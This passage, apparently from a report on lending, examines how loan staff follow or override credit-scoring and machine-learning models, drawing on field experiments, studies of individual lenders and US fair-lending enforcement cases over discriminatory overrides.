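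*The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) examines whether a credit score changes how hard people think. BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, was introducing its first credit-scoring model. Its loan officers visited applicants and collected the facts themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant served at lunch. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then approved the application, rejected it, referred it to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information.

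Committees almost never rejected anyone, because the officers had already screened out weak applicants. The committees mainly set the size of the loan, and they changed the requested amount in 92% of approvals. The trial therefore measured how a score affects who decides and how much thought they give the decision, and it contained few overrides in the usual sense.

The trial ran for four months in eight branches. As a committee began to discuss an application, it learned which of three groups the application was in:

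- In the control group, the committee decided without a score.
- In the first treatment group, it had the score from the start.
- In the second treatment group, it made a provisional decision without the score, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards, and could then revise its decision.

Control committees, which had no score, failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. With a score, that fell by 4.6 percentage points, or about two-fifths, and referrals to regional managers fell by nearly half. The average time spent on each application rose by about 45 seconds from 4.7 minutes, and the extra time went to the difficult ones. Default rates and loan sizes did not change significantly, although the committees were deciding harder cases that they used to refer to managers.

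About three-quarters of the increase in decisions in the second treatment group came before the committee saw the score. The committee had no more information then than a control committee did, so the increase must have come from knowing that the score was coming. Paravisini and Schoar argue that the loan officer knows things about the applicant that colleagues don't, and can be vague or one-sided about them. Knowing that everyone will soon see a score makes that harder, and makes it more embarrassing to pass an easy case to the boss.

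The committees seem to have meant their provisional decisions, although the chance to change their minds might also have made them readier to commit. They rarely changed a decision after seeing the score. None reversed a rejection, and only one referred a loan to the manager after first deciding it.

The bank benefited mostly by saving its managers' time, since a regional manager earns four to eight times a loan officer's basic wage. In an earlier version of the study, *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2012) found a negligible short-run effect on the bank's overall output. The trial may have understated the effect on the committees, because the same people handled all three groups and could have learned from the scored applications how to judge the others.

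A lender that wants its staff to think before they follow or override an engine could copy the second treatment and have them write down their own view before they see the verdict. The lender would then also have a record of their independent judgments, which most lenders lack.

### A risk score or a plain answer

Engines differ in how much information they show the person who decides. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) varied this amount in an experiment with 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who judged simplified versions of real applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The economists had trained a model on repayment data from Home Credit, a consumer lender. Participants saw either no model output, the model's exact probability, or only whether the applicant was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

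The plain answer with a threshold of 50% worked best. With it, participants were right 6 percentage points more often than with no model and 4 points more often than with the exact probability, even though the probability contained more information. They also decided about 7% faster with the plain answer than with the probability.

Giving a loan officer less information can improve her decisions. If the model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, approval is the right decision under the bonus scheme. An officer who has a mild doubt about the file and doesn't quite trust the model reads 55% as weak support and refuses. If she learns only that the chance is above 50%, she might guess 75%, the midpoint of the possible range, which is enough to outweigh her doubt, and she approves. The reverse happens just below the threshold. Seeing only the verdict therefore makes a doubtful officer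 more likely to follow the model in close cases, where she is most likely to override it.

Simplifying the model's output helps only if the loan officer ought to follow the model. Participants in this experiment should have followed it, because their own impressions did not help predict repayment once the model's probability was known. An officer who had phoned the applicant's employer might be better off with the exact probability, since a doubt that justifies overriding a 55% prediction should not be enough to override a 95% one. Agarwal and co-authors, whose work Dreyfuss and Hoong discuss, found no benefit from simplified output when people checked facts with an AI's help.

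Men gained nearly four times as much from the model as women, although both did about equally well without it. People with less industry experience gained more than veterans. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each person the threshold that suits them would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points on average, and that about 45% of participants would need a threshold different from the standard one.

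That gain is a prediction, and the economists designed a second trial with 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors to test it. The trial's public registration (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) listed it as under way in May 2025, with an end date of 7 June. The July 2025 version of *Calibrated Coarsening* still gives only the predicted figure.

### Overriding by habit

An average gain from human review can hide many overrides that made things worse, so it matters why people make those.

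Balakrishnan and co-authors offer an explanation, which *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' guide to a set of papers in *Management Science*, summarises. In three experiments on forecasting demand, people tended to settle on a fixed compromise between their own estimate and the algorithm's:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

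The weight w should depend on whether the person has useful information that the algorithm lacks. People instead kept it roughly constant, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they had none.

Suppose an engine puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, the loan officer thinks it is 25%, and the officer gives her own view a weight of 0.4. Her final estimate is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16%. If the cutoff is 15%, she refuses the loan. If she reached 25% because the applicant's employer told her that the job ends next month, the refusal is right and she should have been more confident in it. If she reached it because of two late card payments that the engine had already counted, her estimate should have stayed at 10% and she should have approved the loan.

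In Balakrishnan and co-authors' experiments, telling people which facts the algorithm uses reduced the problem, because they could then see whether their own information was new. That may be part of why the microlender's evaluators did better when they could see the algorithm's reasons. Fannie Mae already gives mortgage underwriters something similar, a published list of the risk factors that Desktop Underwriter evaluates. An underwriter can see from the list that the engine has already counted those late card payments, but not how much weight it gave them.

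## Lenders that added human review to a machine-learning model

In the experiments, researchers chose what loan staff saw, usually for a few weeks or months. Some lenders have made a similar change in their ordinary business by having a person review the output of a model already in use before the final decision. Their records cover more loans and real pay schemes, but include only what happened after the person decided. To measure what the person added, economists have to estimate how the model would have done alone, and the answer can depend on their method.

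### People, then software, then both

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a licensed lender in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. From 2016 to 2020 its loan officers made all the decisions. From 2021 until mid-2023 a machine-learning model made them without human review. Since then the model has made a recommendation and an officer has decided.

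The company brought people back for two reasons. Regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer cover high risks by charging more. Suppose 30% of a group of borrowers would default, each costing the lender 60% of the loan. To break even, the lender would have to collect interest of (0.3 × 60) ÷ 0.7 = 25.7% from the other 70%. Under the cap, the model has to refuse the whole group, although most of its members would repay. The lender can profit from the group only if someone picks out the members more likely to repay. Competition was also growing, and the company wanted a wider range of customers, for whom it expected soft information to matter more.

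The model uses more than 20,000 variables, including the central bank's credit registry and records of the applicant's spending. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who spends about half an hour online with the applicant and the customer officer who took the application. The loan officer can change any part of the recommendation but has to write down why. The company hired these loan officers from other financial institutions, and they are not the ones who made the decisions before 2021.

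### Six approvals in ten went against the model

The study covers 18,490 credit lines that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. In the US mortgage records for 2018 and 2019, 2.8% of approved loans were low-side overrides, meaning that lenders approved them against an automated recommendation to refuse. The company told the economists that officers rarely refused anyone the model had approved. Officers were also more generous than the model on terms.

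| Average | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

A figure as high as 61% means that officers were doing much more than catching the model's occasional mistakes. The company wanted to grow and could have done so by lowering the model's cutoff, but the study has no borrowers approved that way to compare with the ones the officers chose. The study also lacks the low-side override rate because, according to Chen and colleagues, Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping records of applicants it turned down.

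### What one officer's decision was worth

For each loan, the economists calculated

officer's contribution = (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the model's terms) ÷ amount borrowed

The first profit is the borrower's repayments, discounted at the Chinese interbank lending rate, minus the amount the company lent. The second has to be an estimate, because borrowers whose terms an officer changed never received the model's terms.

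In the paper's worked example, the model recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8%. The officer raised the limit to ¥200,000 and cut the rate to 13.8%. The borrower took ¥100,000 and repaid it within the year, and the company made ¥5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that with the model's lower limit, the borrower would have taken half as much, ¥50,000 at 15.8%, and repaid it on the same schedule, for a profit of ¥3,491. The officer's contribution is (5,933 − 3,491) ÷ 100,000 = 2.4%.

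But the model's limit was ¥100,000, so this borrower could have taken the same amount without the officer's help. The profit at the model's rate would then have been 2 × 3,491 = ¥6,982, and the officer would have cost the company about 1% of the loan. The economists defend their assumption by showing that borrowing rose almost in step with the limit. But officers presumably give higher limits to people who want to borrow more, so we can't infer from that pattern what the same person would have borrowed with a lower limit.

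Chen and colleagues also assume that if the company had followed the model and refused an applicant, it would have lent the money to someone else at the average rate on the previous month's loans.

### A small average that changed sign

On these assumptions, the company made an average of ¥13,153 per loan, 9% more than the estimated ¥12,109 it would have made on the model's terms. The officers' mean and median contributions were both about 0.2% of the amount borrowed. Officers added value on 57% of loans and lost money relative to the model on 43%, according to Chen and colleagues' conference slides. The largest losses were bigger than the largest gains. Even after the economists capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end, contributions ranged from −23.6% to +11.4%.

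A December 2025 version of the study had a mean of about −0.5%, a median near zero and a gain in 52% of cases. That version priced the refused applicants' loans at the rate the model had suggested, while the later one uses the previous month's average. The change probably explains most of the reversal, since it lowers the average interest rate on the model's side from 18.2% to 16.4%, which makes following the model look less profitable.

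Neither rate is quite right. The company would never have charged the model's rate to people it refused. But officers set the rates on the previous month's loans, including any discounts, and a company that followed the model would have charged its other borrowers closer to 18%. The newer assumption therefore makes the officers look somewhat better than they should. The average is so close to zero, and its sign depends so much on which rate is assumed, that the study can't show whether the officers were worth employing, particularly as the profit formula leaves out their pay.

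Much of the value the formula measures comes from lending more. Differences in the credit limit alone explained about 37% of the variation in officers' contributions. Overriding a refusal explained less than 3% and made no difference once the economists also controlled for the limit, the rate and the term. Officers offered 27% more credit than the model would have and earned 9% more profit, so their profit per yuan lent was lower.

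### What helped and what hurt

Chen and colleagues were more interested in explaining the wide variation around these averages. They trained a language model on 2,000 officers' comments that research assistants had classified by subject, then used it to sort the rest. They then compared loans that the same officer had approved, adjusting for the month and the borrower's industry. The last column shows how much larger or smaller the officer's contribution was when each feature was present, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

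| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions the family's support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Comment discusses the firm's prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Borrower also owes money to other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
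| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues' pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already used | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval came around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
| Approval came in the busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.23 |

The first five rows are signs of soft information. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because he was renovating the family home, and that the work was now finished. A model given only the rising debt would give him a lower score.

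The effect of home ties is consistent with favouritism. The company assigns applications at random, so officers could not have chosen applicants from their own province. Sales pressure comes partly from a large screen in the company's meeting room that shows everyone's approvals as they happen. Remote areas matter because officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they aren't misrepresenting applications, and they probably visit those in remote areas less often.

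The economists interpret the results for other debts and repeated document requests as signs of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it does better. Borrowers with several loans are complicated cases, in which a model with thousands of variables should have the advantage, and the officers' screens flag them. One officer told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." But an officer might also ask for a bank statement again because something about the applicant seemed wrong, and the result for repeated requests is no longer statistically significant when the regression includes all twelve features. Together with the controls, the twelve features explain only about 3% of the variation.

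The evidence for the harmful features is more robust than the evidence for the helpful ones. When Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have taken the same amount under the model's limit, or as much of it as that limit allowed, the results for home ties, sales pressure, remote areas and other debts all remained significant. Only two of the five signs of soft information remained significant: explanations of lawsuits and cash flow, and referrals. This may be partly because an officer who wants to lend far more than the model recommends has more to justify and so writes more, while the larger loan by itself raises the measured contribution.

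### When the company began to count defaults

Until July 2024 the company paid officers a salary and a bonus without formally considering how their loans turned out. It then began to judge them half on the number of loans they approved and half on the default rate of loans from the previous 12 months.

The penalty for a home tie shrank from 1.57 points in the first half of the year to 0.31 in the second, and the penalty for remote areas shrank from 0.88 to 0.20. The value of comments about family support rose from 0.20 points to 0.79, and comments about the firm's prospects also became more valuable. Officers seem to have asked better questions and done fewer favours when they bore the consequences of defaults on their loans.

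Other penalties grew. The penalty for approving loans while behind colleagues' pace rose from 0.60 to 0.94 points, which is not surprising because half the assessment still depended on volume. The penalty for borrowers with other debts rose from 1.32 to 1.72, and the busiest hours, which had carried no penalty before, now carried one of 0.60. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once their pay depended on quality, and that careful decisions tired them more.

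The whole company changed at once, so no officers remained under the old rules for comparison. At about the same time, it separated the loan and sales departments, which one executive had run together, and that alone could have reduced favours. The later loans may also differ from the earlier ones because the economists dropped any credit line with drawings that had not yet fallen due. This removed more of the recent lines, leaving 11,375 loans from the first half of the year and 7,115 from the second.

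### The loans that nobody made

Liu, whose own study had separated Chinese loan officers' skill with numbers from their skill at asking questions, discussed the paper at a conference. His main objection is that Chen and colleagues never observed the outcome under the model's terms, and instead assume the same risk of default under both sets of terms. If that were true, the model's recommendation to refuse someone, or to lend less, would contain no information about whether the borrower would repay, which is what the model is meant to predict.

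The assumption matters most when an officer makes a bad mistake. In an invented example, an officer lends ¥100,000 to an applicant the model would refuse. The borrower stops paying, and the company recovers only ¥70,000. If the company had followed the model, it would have lent the money to somebody else, who would probably have repaid it with a profit of perhaps ¥6,000. The override therefore cost the company ¥36,000. The study's calculation, however, uses this borrower's repayment record for the replacement loan, so that loan fails too. If the two loans are the same size, the officer's calculated contribution is close to zero.

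Chen and colleagues reply that their results hold up when they use only the 15,513 loans that never fell more than ten days behind, where equal risk is more plausible. Most of the results do hold up, but excluding the other 2,977 loans also excludes the cases Liu is worried about, in which a larger or longer loan pushed the borrower into trouble.

Their better defence is that the company loses little principal. About 16% of the loans were more than ten days late at some point, but China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company pursues late payers through visits, calls to relatives and finally the courts. Few loans ended in a real loss, so the average may be only slightly distorted. But the formula leaves out the cost of collection, so it overstates the value an officer adds by approving a borrower who has to be pursued.

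Liu's other objection is about the missing refusals. Chen and colleagues argue that these don't matter, because people and model nearly always agreed on them. Liu accepts this for the average but not for the comparisons. If officers approve a doubtful applicant only when they have heard something good about him, approved loans with favourable comments are a selected group, and soft information will look more valuable than it is. He thinks the bias probably makes the measured harm from home ties and sales pressure too small. He suggests that the company report how many model-approved applicants its officers refused. He would worry little if the share were below 5%, but at 20% or 30% he thinks the comparisons would need much stronger caveats.

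Randomly assigning applications to officers could in principle work better than any of these corrections. Economists used random assignment at the British high-cost lender to compare strict and lenient examiners and estimate the value of the loans on which they differed. That calculation requires each officer's approval rate, which nobody outside the company can work out without records of the refusals.

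### Checking borrowers after a model has set the price

At LendingClub, a large US platform for personal loans, staff verified some borrowers' details after an algorithm had priced their loans. In *Second Opinions*, a poster for the machine-learning conference ICML, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) used the platform's records for 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

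The verified borrowers paid higher interest rates. The increases predicted default better than the algorithm's rate did by itself, and Woo and colleagues inferred that the reviewers had noticed risks the algorithm missed. Higher rates can also cause defaults, so they used a 2016 shock to the platform's funding to separate the two effects. They concluded that the increases mostly identified risky borrowers rather than causing defaults.

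They offer two reasons for the increases, that reviewers interpret the same facts differently from the algorithm and err on the side of caution. If the algorithm's rates were right on average and the platform chose borrowers for review at random, accurate review should have raised some rates and lowered others, with little effect on the average. A rise in the average means that the algorithm's rates were too low on average or that reviewers added a safety margin. In the second case, borrowers would pay that margin because they happened to be reviewed.

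These findings depend on the platform having chosen borrowers for review at random. Woo and colleagues write that it "also" chose borrowers at random when it had no need to review them, which implies that it chose others for a reason. Suppose two borrowers have the same credit score, income and debts, but one has opened three new accounts in the past month. The algorithm charges her two percentage points more because of the new accounts, which also trigger a review. The reviewer confirms her payslip and changes nothing. Borrowers like her also default more often, so selection alone would give verified borrowers both higher rates and more defaults than their matches.

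Borrowers also choose whether to complete a check. A page on a Harvard website cites a 2010 case study in which half of LendingClub's pre-approved borrowers who needed verification did not complete it, because they did not reply or sent too little information. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants who look alike on paper, 60 have a 10% chance of default and 40 have a 25% chance, for an average of 16%. Safer borrowers can find another loan more easily, so 35 of them might give up, along with 15 of the riskier ones. The remaining 50 would default 17.5% of the time. If the reviewers had added half a point to everybody's rate without looking at the files, the increase would still seem to predict default. The bias could also go the other way if most of the people who drop out had exaggerated their income.

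According to the same page, the platform verified facts by hand, for instance by contacting an employer's personnel department. Reviewers who did that had more information than the algorithm, and some increases may reflect a corrected income. That would still be a good reason to verify applicants' information, but it weakens the case that reviewers did better than the algorithm with the same facts.

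A cleaner test would use only the borrowers chosen by lottery and compare all of them, including those who dropped out, with people the lottery did not choose. Until someone runs that test, *Second Opinions* is suggestive evidence that review after pricing detects additional risk, and weaker evidence about how it does so.

### Loans that no person decides

Many consumer loans involve no human reviewer who could override the model. Upstart, a US marketplace whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, states in its results releases that more than 90% of its loans are "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". The share was 91% in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Automation came later to home loans, where the share Upstart approved automatically rose from under 1%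 in June 2025 to 10% in September and 20% in October.

The 90% figure covers one company, and the qualifier "by Upstart" means it may not count human involvement at the partner banks. It is also a share of completed loans, so it understates how often people get involved. Suppose the software approves 1,090 applicants and asks 180 of them for documents that an employee will check. If half of those 180 drop out, as at LendingClub, the platform makes 910 automated loans and 90 checked ones. It can accurately report that 91% of its loans were fully automated, although it sent 16.5% of approved applicants to a person.

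A high automated share does not show that the decisions were good. In an amended filing for the quarter to June 2026, Upstart (2026) forecast that its personal loans from five quarters of 2023 and 2024, excluding very small loans, would fall short of their target returns. Human reviewers might have done no better, since they would have faced the same economy. But people reviewed so few of the loans that the company has little evidence of its own about how they would have done.

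## Enforcement cases over unguided overrides

In the 1990s, Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Jackson, Mississippi, scored loan applicants but let each loan officer disregard the score. In September 1999 the federal government sued the bank for race discrimination and settled with it the same day. The bank denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

### Deposit Guaranty

The case concerned home improvement loans, usually for about $5,000, applied for between January 1995 and April 1998. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint*, the bank scored about two-thirds of the applications. It used an ordinary points scorecard that included credit history and had a cutoff.

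Any loan officer could override the score in either direction without asking a central office. The government alleged that the bank did not strictly follow its written guidelines, that officers applied their criteria inconsistently and recorded them poorly, and that nobody adequately monitored the decisions. It did not allege that the points themselves were biased.

Between 1995 and 1997 the bank declined 493 of 5,513 White applicants (8.9%) and 830 of 2,597 Black applicants (32.0%). Those figures combine scored and unscored applications and don't account for differences in credit. The OCC, the bank's regulator, made a more serious allegation after analysing the scored loans. It calculated that the bank was at least three times as likely to reject Black applicants as similar White applicants, after allowing for the other factors the bank used.

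The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* also describes the mechanism, in which officers made high-side overrides more often for Black applicants than for similar White ones, and low-side overrides less often. It gives no override rates, but an invented example with 100 applicants from each group and identical scores shows how large the effect can be.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
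|---|---|---|
| Passed the score | 80 | 80 |
| Passed, but the officer declined | 2 | 12 |
| Failed the score | 20 | 20 |
| Failed, but the officer approved | 12 | 2 |
| Overrides | 14 | 14 |
| Refusals | 10 | 30 |

The scoring system treats both groups the same, and officers override it 14% of the time for each, yet they refuse three times as many Black applicants. A bank that tracked only its total override rate, even separately by race, would miss this disparity. It would also have to separate overrides that turn approvals into denials from those that turn denials into approvals.

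Deposit Guaranty National Bank agreed to pay $3 million. The parties based that sum on an average of $12,000 for each refused application, more than twice the typical loan, and the government expected to compensate about 250 people. According to the Department of Justice's *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999), it was the first case in which the department alleged discrimination in an underwriting process that relied partly on credit scores. The bank maintained that it had non-discriminatory reasons for the disparities and had settled to avoid the cost of litigation.

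Much of the remedy was already in place. First American, which bought Deposit Guaranty's parent company in May 1998, had moved the decisions from the branches to a central underwriting unit. The settlement bound it for three years to keep subjective decisions on these loans away from branch officers. Under First American's system:

- senior underwriters reviewed every refusal a second time
- only a few senior managers could make policy overrides
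- the bank capped the percentage of overrides, at a level the agreement does not give
- a committee checked decisions for consistency every week
- a committee of the board reviewed lending patterns, including differences by race, every quarter

A second review of refusals would not have been enough by itself. In the invented example, it would pick up the 12 Black applicants who passed and were refused. The other 18 failed, so their refusals were consistent with the score. Someone would also have to examine the approvals to find the 12 White applicants who failed but got loans.

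### What the OCC appeal turned on

Before the case reached the Justice Department, a large bank appealed the OCC's conclusion to the agency's ombudsman. The OCC's *Appeal of Potential Violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1999) does not name the bank, but the loans, the dates and the use of scoring match Deposit Guaranty.

The appeal turned on whether a regression was enough. Examiners had compared individual files and reached no clear conclusion. Their statistical model, however, indicated that Black applicants were approximately four times more likely to be denied than similar White ones. (If the OCC meant odds, as regressions of this kind usually report, that is consistent with the later "at least three times". With a White refusal rate of 8.9%, quadrupling the odds gives a Black rate of about 28%.)

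The bank objected that the OCC had relied on the regression alone, contrary to the agency's own examination procedures, and had not identified any comparably unqualified White applicant who got credit. It also said that the model left out two key underwriting factors, that the OCC had sampled refused minority applicants according to the reason for refusal, and that the result was no longer significant at the 95% level if one minority application was removed. Two analyses that the bank had commissioned or prepared found no discrimination.

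The objection about the single application is the most worrying because it suggests that the estimate was fragile. The ombudsman does not answer it directly in the published decision. Sampling extra refusals is a normal way to study an uncommon outcome, but choosing them by the reason for refusal could distort the comparison.

In its defence, the OCC argued that the bank's own practices had made file comparison a poor test. Examiners who compare files look for a White applicant who got a loan despite the same weakness that led the lender to deny a Black applicant. That works if the lender has a consistent standard. At this bank, underwriters followed neither the score nor the written guidelines and used varying criteria, so almost any pair of files could differ in some way that might have mattered. A regression can test for a pattern across all the files, although it too needs data on whatever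 the officers considered.

The ombudsman upheld the referral. He had to decide only whether the OCC had "reason to believe" that the bank had discriminated, a much lower standard than proof. The Justice Department then reviewed the OCC's analysis and the applicants' scores and files before it sued.

### Associates: separate cutoffs

In *United States v. Associates National Bank*, the alleged discrimination came from separate cutoffs, not overrides. The Delaware bank issued a credit card with Unocal, which ran petrol stations in California. From about November 1994, the bank offered application forms in Spanish as well as English, and kept the Spanish-language applications in a separate computer file coded "Hispanic".

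The bank sorted applicants into five risk levels and set a minimum score for each. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint*, in January 1996 the bank lowered the minimum scores and raised the credit limits for people who applied in English, but left both unchanged for people who applied in Spanish. Until at least April 1997, a score high enough to get a card with the English form could be too low with the Spanish form. The bank also left Spanish-language cardholders out of some promotions.

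The government alleged that this was intentional. According to an OCC summary of a 1998 appeal, which again matches the case without naming the bank, the bank said that it reviewed its largest files first and considered the Spanish-language file, with fewer than 2,000 accounts, too small to review. The ombudsman nevertheless upheld the referral. The bank's lawyers said that it had loosened the main standards because the card was growing too slowly, according to American Banker's *Justice Sees Loan Bias In Associates' Card Business*.

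Associates National Bank denied breaking the law but agreed in a January 2001 settlement to pay $1.5 million to compensate several hundred people (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Settles Lending Discrimination Suit Against Associates National Bank*, 2001). It had changed its practices after the OCC raised the problem.

An employee who followed the system's verdict on every Spanish-language application would have applied the stricter standard every time without making any overrides. But the evidence was much simpler than at Deposit Guaranty, because anyone could see the difference by comparing the two sets of cutoffs, without a regression.

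### Overrides at a student lender

A more recent Massachusetts case most closely resembles Deposit Guaranty. Earnest, a student loan company, used models that recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. But according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, underwriters overrode the recommendations at their own discretion until 2018, and the company had no practice of recording these overrides.

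The underwriters' guidance included a five-page list of factors but no instructions for weighing them against each other. For example, an underwriter could offer a lower rate to someone who worked at a top law firm, even if the model's score called for a higher one. In internal messages, staff worried about colleagues misapplying adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases.

In the Earnest case, the attorney general alleged that similar applicants sometimes got different outcomes, but she did not compare overrides by race. Her specific claim of racial disparity was about the model, which until September 2017 used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The case is therefore better evidence of poorly controlled overrides than of biased ones.

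The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions. The Deposit Guaranty papers contain no such allegation. If underwriters had favoured certain careers for no good reason, a model trained to imitate them could apply the same preference to every applicant. The company's override rate would then fall because underwriters and the model would agree more often.

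Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle all of them, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Under the settlement, announced on 10 July 2025, if Earnest still uses human judgement in underwriting, it must document every such decision, keep the records for at least four years and put controls on overrides.

### Discretion without a verdict to override

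Other cases involve similarly loose discretion where no automated system had approved or declined the applicant. BancorpSouth, a Mississippi bank, had two departments that made mortgage loans. One used an automated system for nearly all its decisions. In the other, loan officers made decisions by hand and did not have to record their reasons. Their policy did not mention credit scores for most loans.

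In its complaint, the Department of Justice calculated that in 2011 and 2012 the manual department denied about 20% of Black applicants for first mortgages, compared with about 11% if they had been White. The gap was 9.5 percentage points. In 2013 the bank began moving these decisions to a central team, but gave that team the same discretion the loan officers had. The gap that year was 16.8 points, with about 27% denied instead of 10%.

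The figures do not separate the central team's decisions from the loan officers', and the move was not complete until March 2014, so the central team may not have caused the increase. Still, Deposit Guaranty's remedy combined central underwriting with limits on discretion, and BancorpSouth's experience gives reason to doubt that centralising alone would have worked.

In a recorded meeting in 2012, a manager in the automated department told staff to turn down minority applicants within 21 days and not to spend time helping borderline ones improve their credit scores. White applicants had no such deadline. The manager said she was worried about lawsuits over delays. If staff refuse to help a borderline applicant, the applicant may fail the automated check, and the lender's refusal will then match the verdict.

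BancorpSouth settled in 2016 without admitting or denying the allegations, which also covered pricing and avoiding minority neighbourhoods. The Department of Justice's *Consent Order* (2016) required the bank to define when it would allow exceptions to its underwriting rules and to document the reason for each one.

Citibank's employees, by contrast, did have guidance. In its *Consent Order* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that staff who manually reviewed store credit card applications between 2015 and 2021 often refused people whose surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan", especially around Glendale, California. Staff associated these names with Armenians, whom they suspected of fraud. The bank took action against employees who failed to identify and refuse such applicants, and supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing.

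The OCC told banks to count overrides by treating everyone below automatic approval as a decline, so these refusals would not appear in the count. The recorded reasons would not have helped an auditor either. One employee asked a colleague to suggest some, then entered "possible credit abuse". Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid a $24.5 million penalty and compensation, and the bureau ended the order in October 2025, according to the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025).

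Federal examiners have also found unequal treatment in exceptions to a lender's prices, such as a lower rate to match a competitor's offer. In findings from 2021, the CFPB reported that mortgage lenders had discriminated against Black and female borrowers in these exceptions and had weak controls over how loan officers granted them. It found a similar problem in 2023, according to Cooley's *Latest CFPB Supervisory Highlights Identify Novel Violations Across Host of Financial Products* (2023). Pricing exceptions were one of the two most common subjects of its fair-lending citations that year, according to Dhaliwal and Madia's *Key Takeaways from the CFPB's 2023 Fair Lending Report*. Borrowers in these cases are approved, consistent with the engine's verdict, but pay more for the loan.

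### How common is it?

Enforcement files are a poor guide to how common unguided overrides are, because few lenders end up in them. Regulators sent the Justice Department 25 fair-lending referrals in 1997, seven in 1998, seven in 1999 and five in 2000, according to the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's 2000 Annual Report to Congress* (2001). Many had nothing to do with overrides. One of the five referrals in 2000 concerned a bank that gave a discount to customers aged 50 and over, when the law allowed such programmes only for those aged 62 and over.

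In *The Attorney General's 1999 Annual Report to Congress* (2000), the Department of Justice described another investigation, still open, into credit-score overrides similar to those at Deposit Guaranty. It had read several hundred loan files for that investigation. The department did not mention it in the following year's report, and it filed no new lending cases in 2001. The lender may have had a good explanation, or the evidence may have been too weak to use.

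Lenders that settle are likely to be extreme cases, since large gaps attract examiners. Deposit Guaranty allegedly refused Black applicants at least three times as often as similar White ones, whereas across the mortgage market in 2018 and 2019 Black applicants were refused about an eighth more often. The two figures also cover different dates and types of loan, which makes them harder to compare. The files don't contain repayment records that would show whether the overrides kept out bad loans.

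A lack of cases would not prove that the problem is rare, because a lender that keeps no record of its overrides is hard to investigate. Regulators have also narrowed what they look for. The FDIC told the banks it supervises that it would evaluate discrimination only through evidence of disparate treatment (FDIC, 2025), and the CFPB has since adopted a similar limit for credit generally. The government could still bring a case like Deposit Guaranty, where it alleged intent. But a claim that loose discretion harmed Black applicants more would no longer be enough for either agency without evidence that race influenced the decisions.

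## How lenders and regulators police override rates

Lenders that control overrides well tend to write down who may override and for what reasons, record a reason each time, have a second person sign, and review the records every month. The OCC described most of these steps in the appendix to its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. It withdrew the bulletin in April 2026, but the steps are still a useful checklist.

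### Written authority and recorded reasons

The OCC told banks to set clear guidelines on who may override a score and when. A typical scheme (this example is invented) might let an analyst approve applicants up to 10 points below the cutoff, let a senior underwriter approve those up to 25 points below, and send anything lower to a committee. It might also bar everyone from reversing a decline for suspected fraud.

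Some lenders also have a colleague reread refusals before they go out. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that a subjective second review can produce unlawful disparities if the lender has no consistent guidelines for it. The paper raises the same concern about counteroffers, such as a smaller loan or a higher rate. A count of approvals and refusals won't show whether a lender makes counteroffers to some weak applicants and refuses similar ones.

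The employee then records a reason, usually as a code. The OCC wanted banks to track overrides by reason so that they could check whether staff were following policy and how each kind of override turned out. A useful code identifies a fact that someone else can verify, such as deposits above a stated amount. The code "Other" is nearly useless. Staff can also enter a false code, as they did at Citibank.

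The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for its examiners, describes automated systems that sort applications into approve, decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The last two generally go to a person. The OCC expects a clear audit trail for approvals and tells examiners to look for monitoring reports and for an independent team, such as internal audit, that periodically checks the manual decisions. If the bank keeps only the final decision, an auditor can't tell whether the employee agreed with the recommendation or reversed it.

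### A second signature

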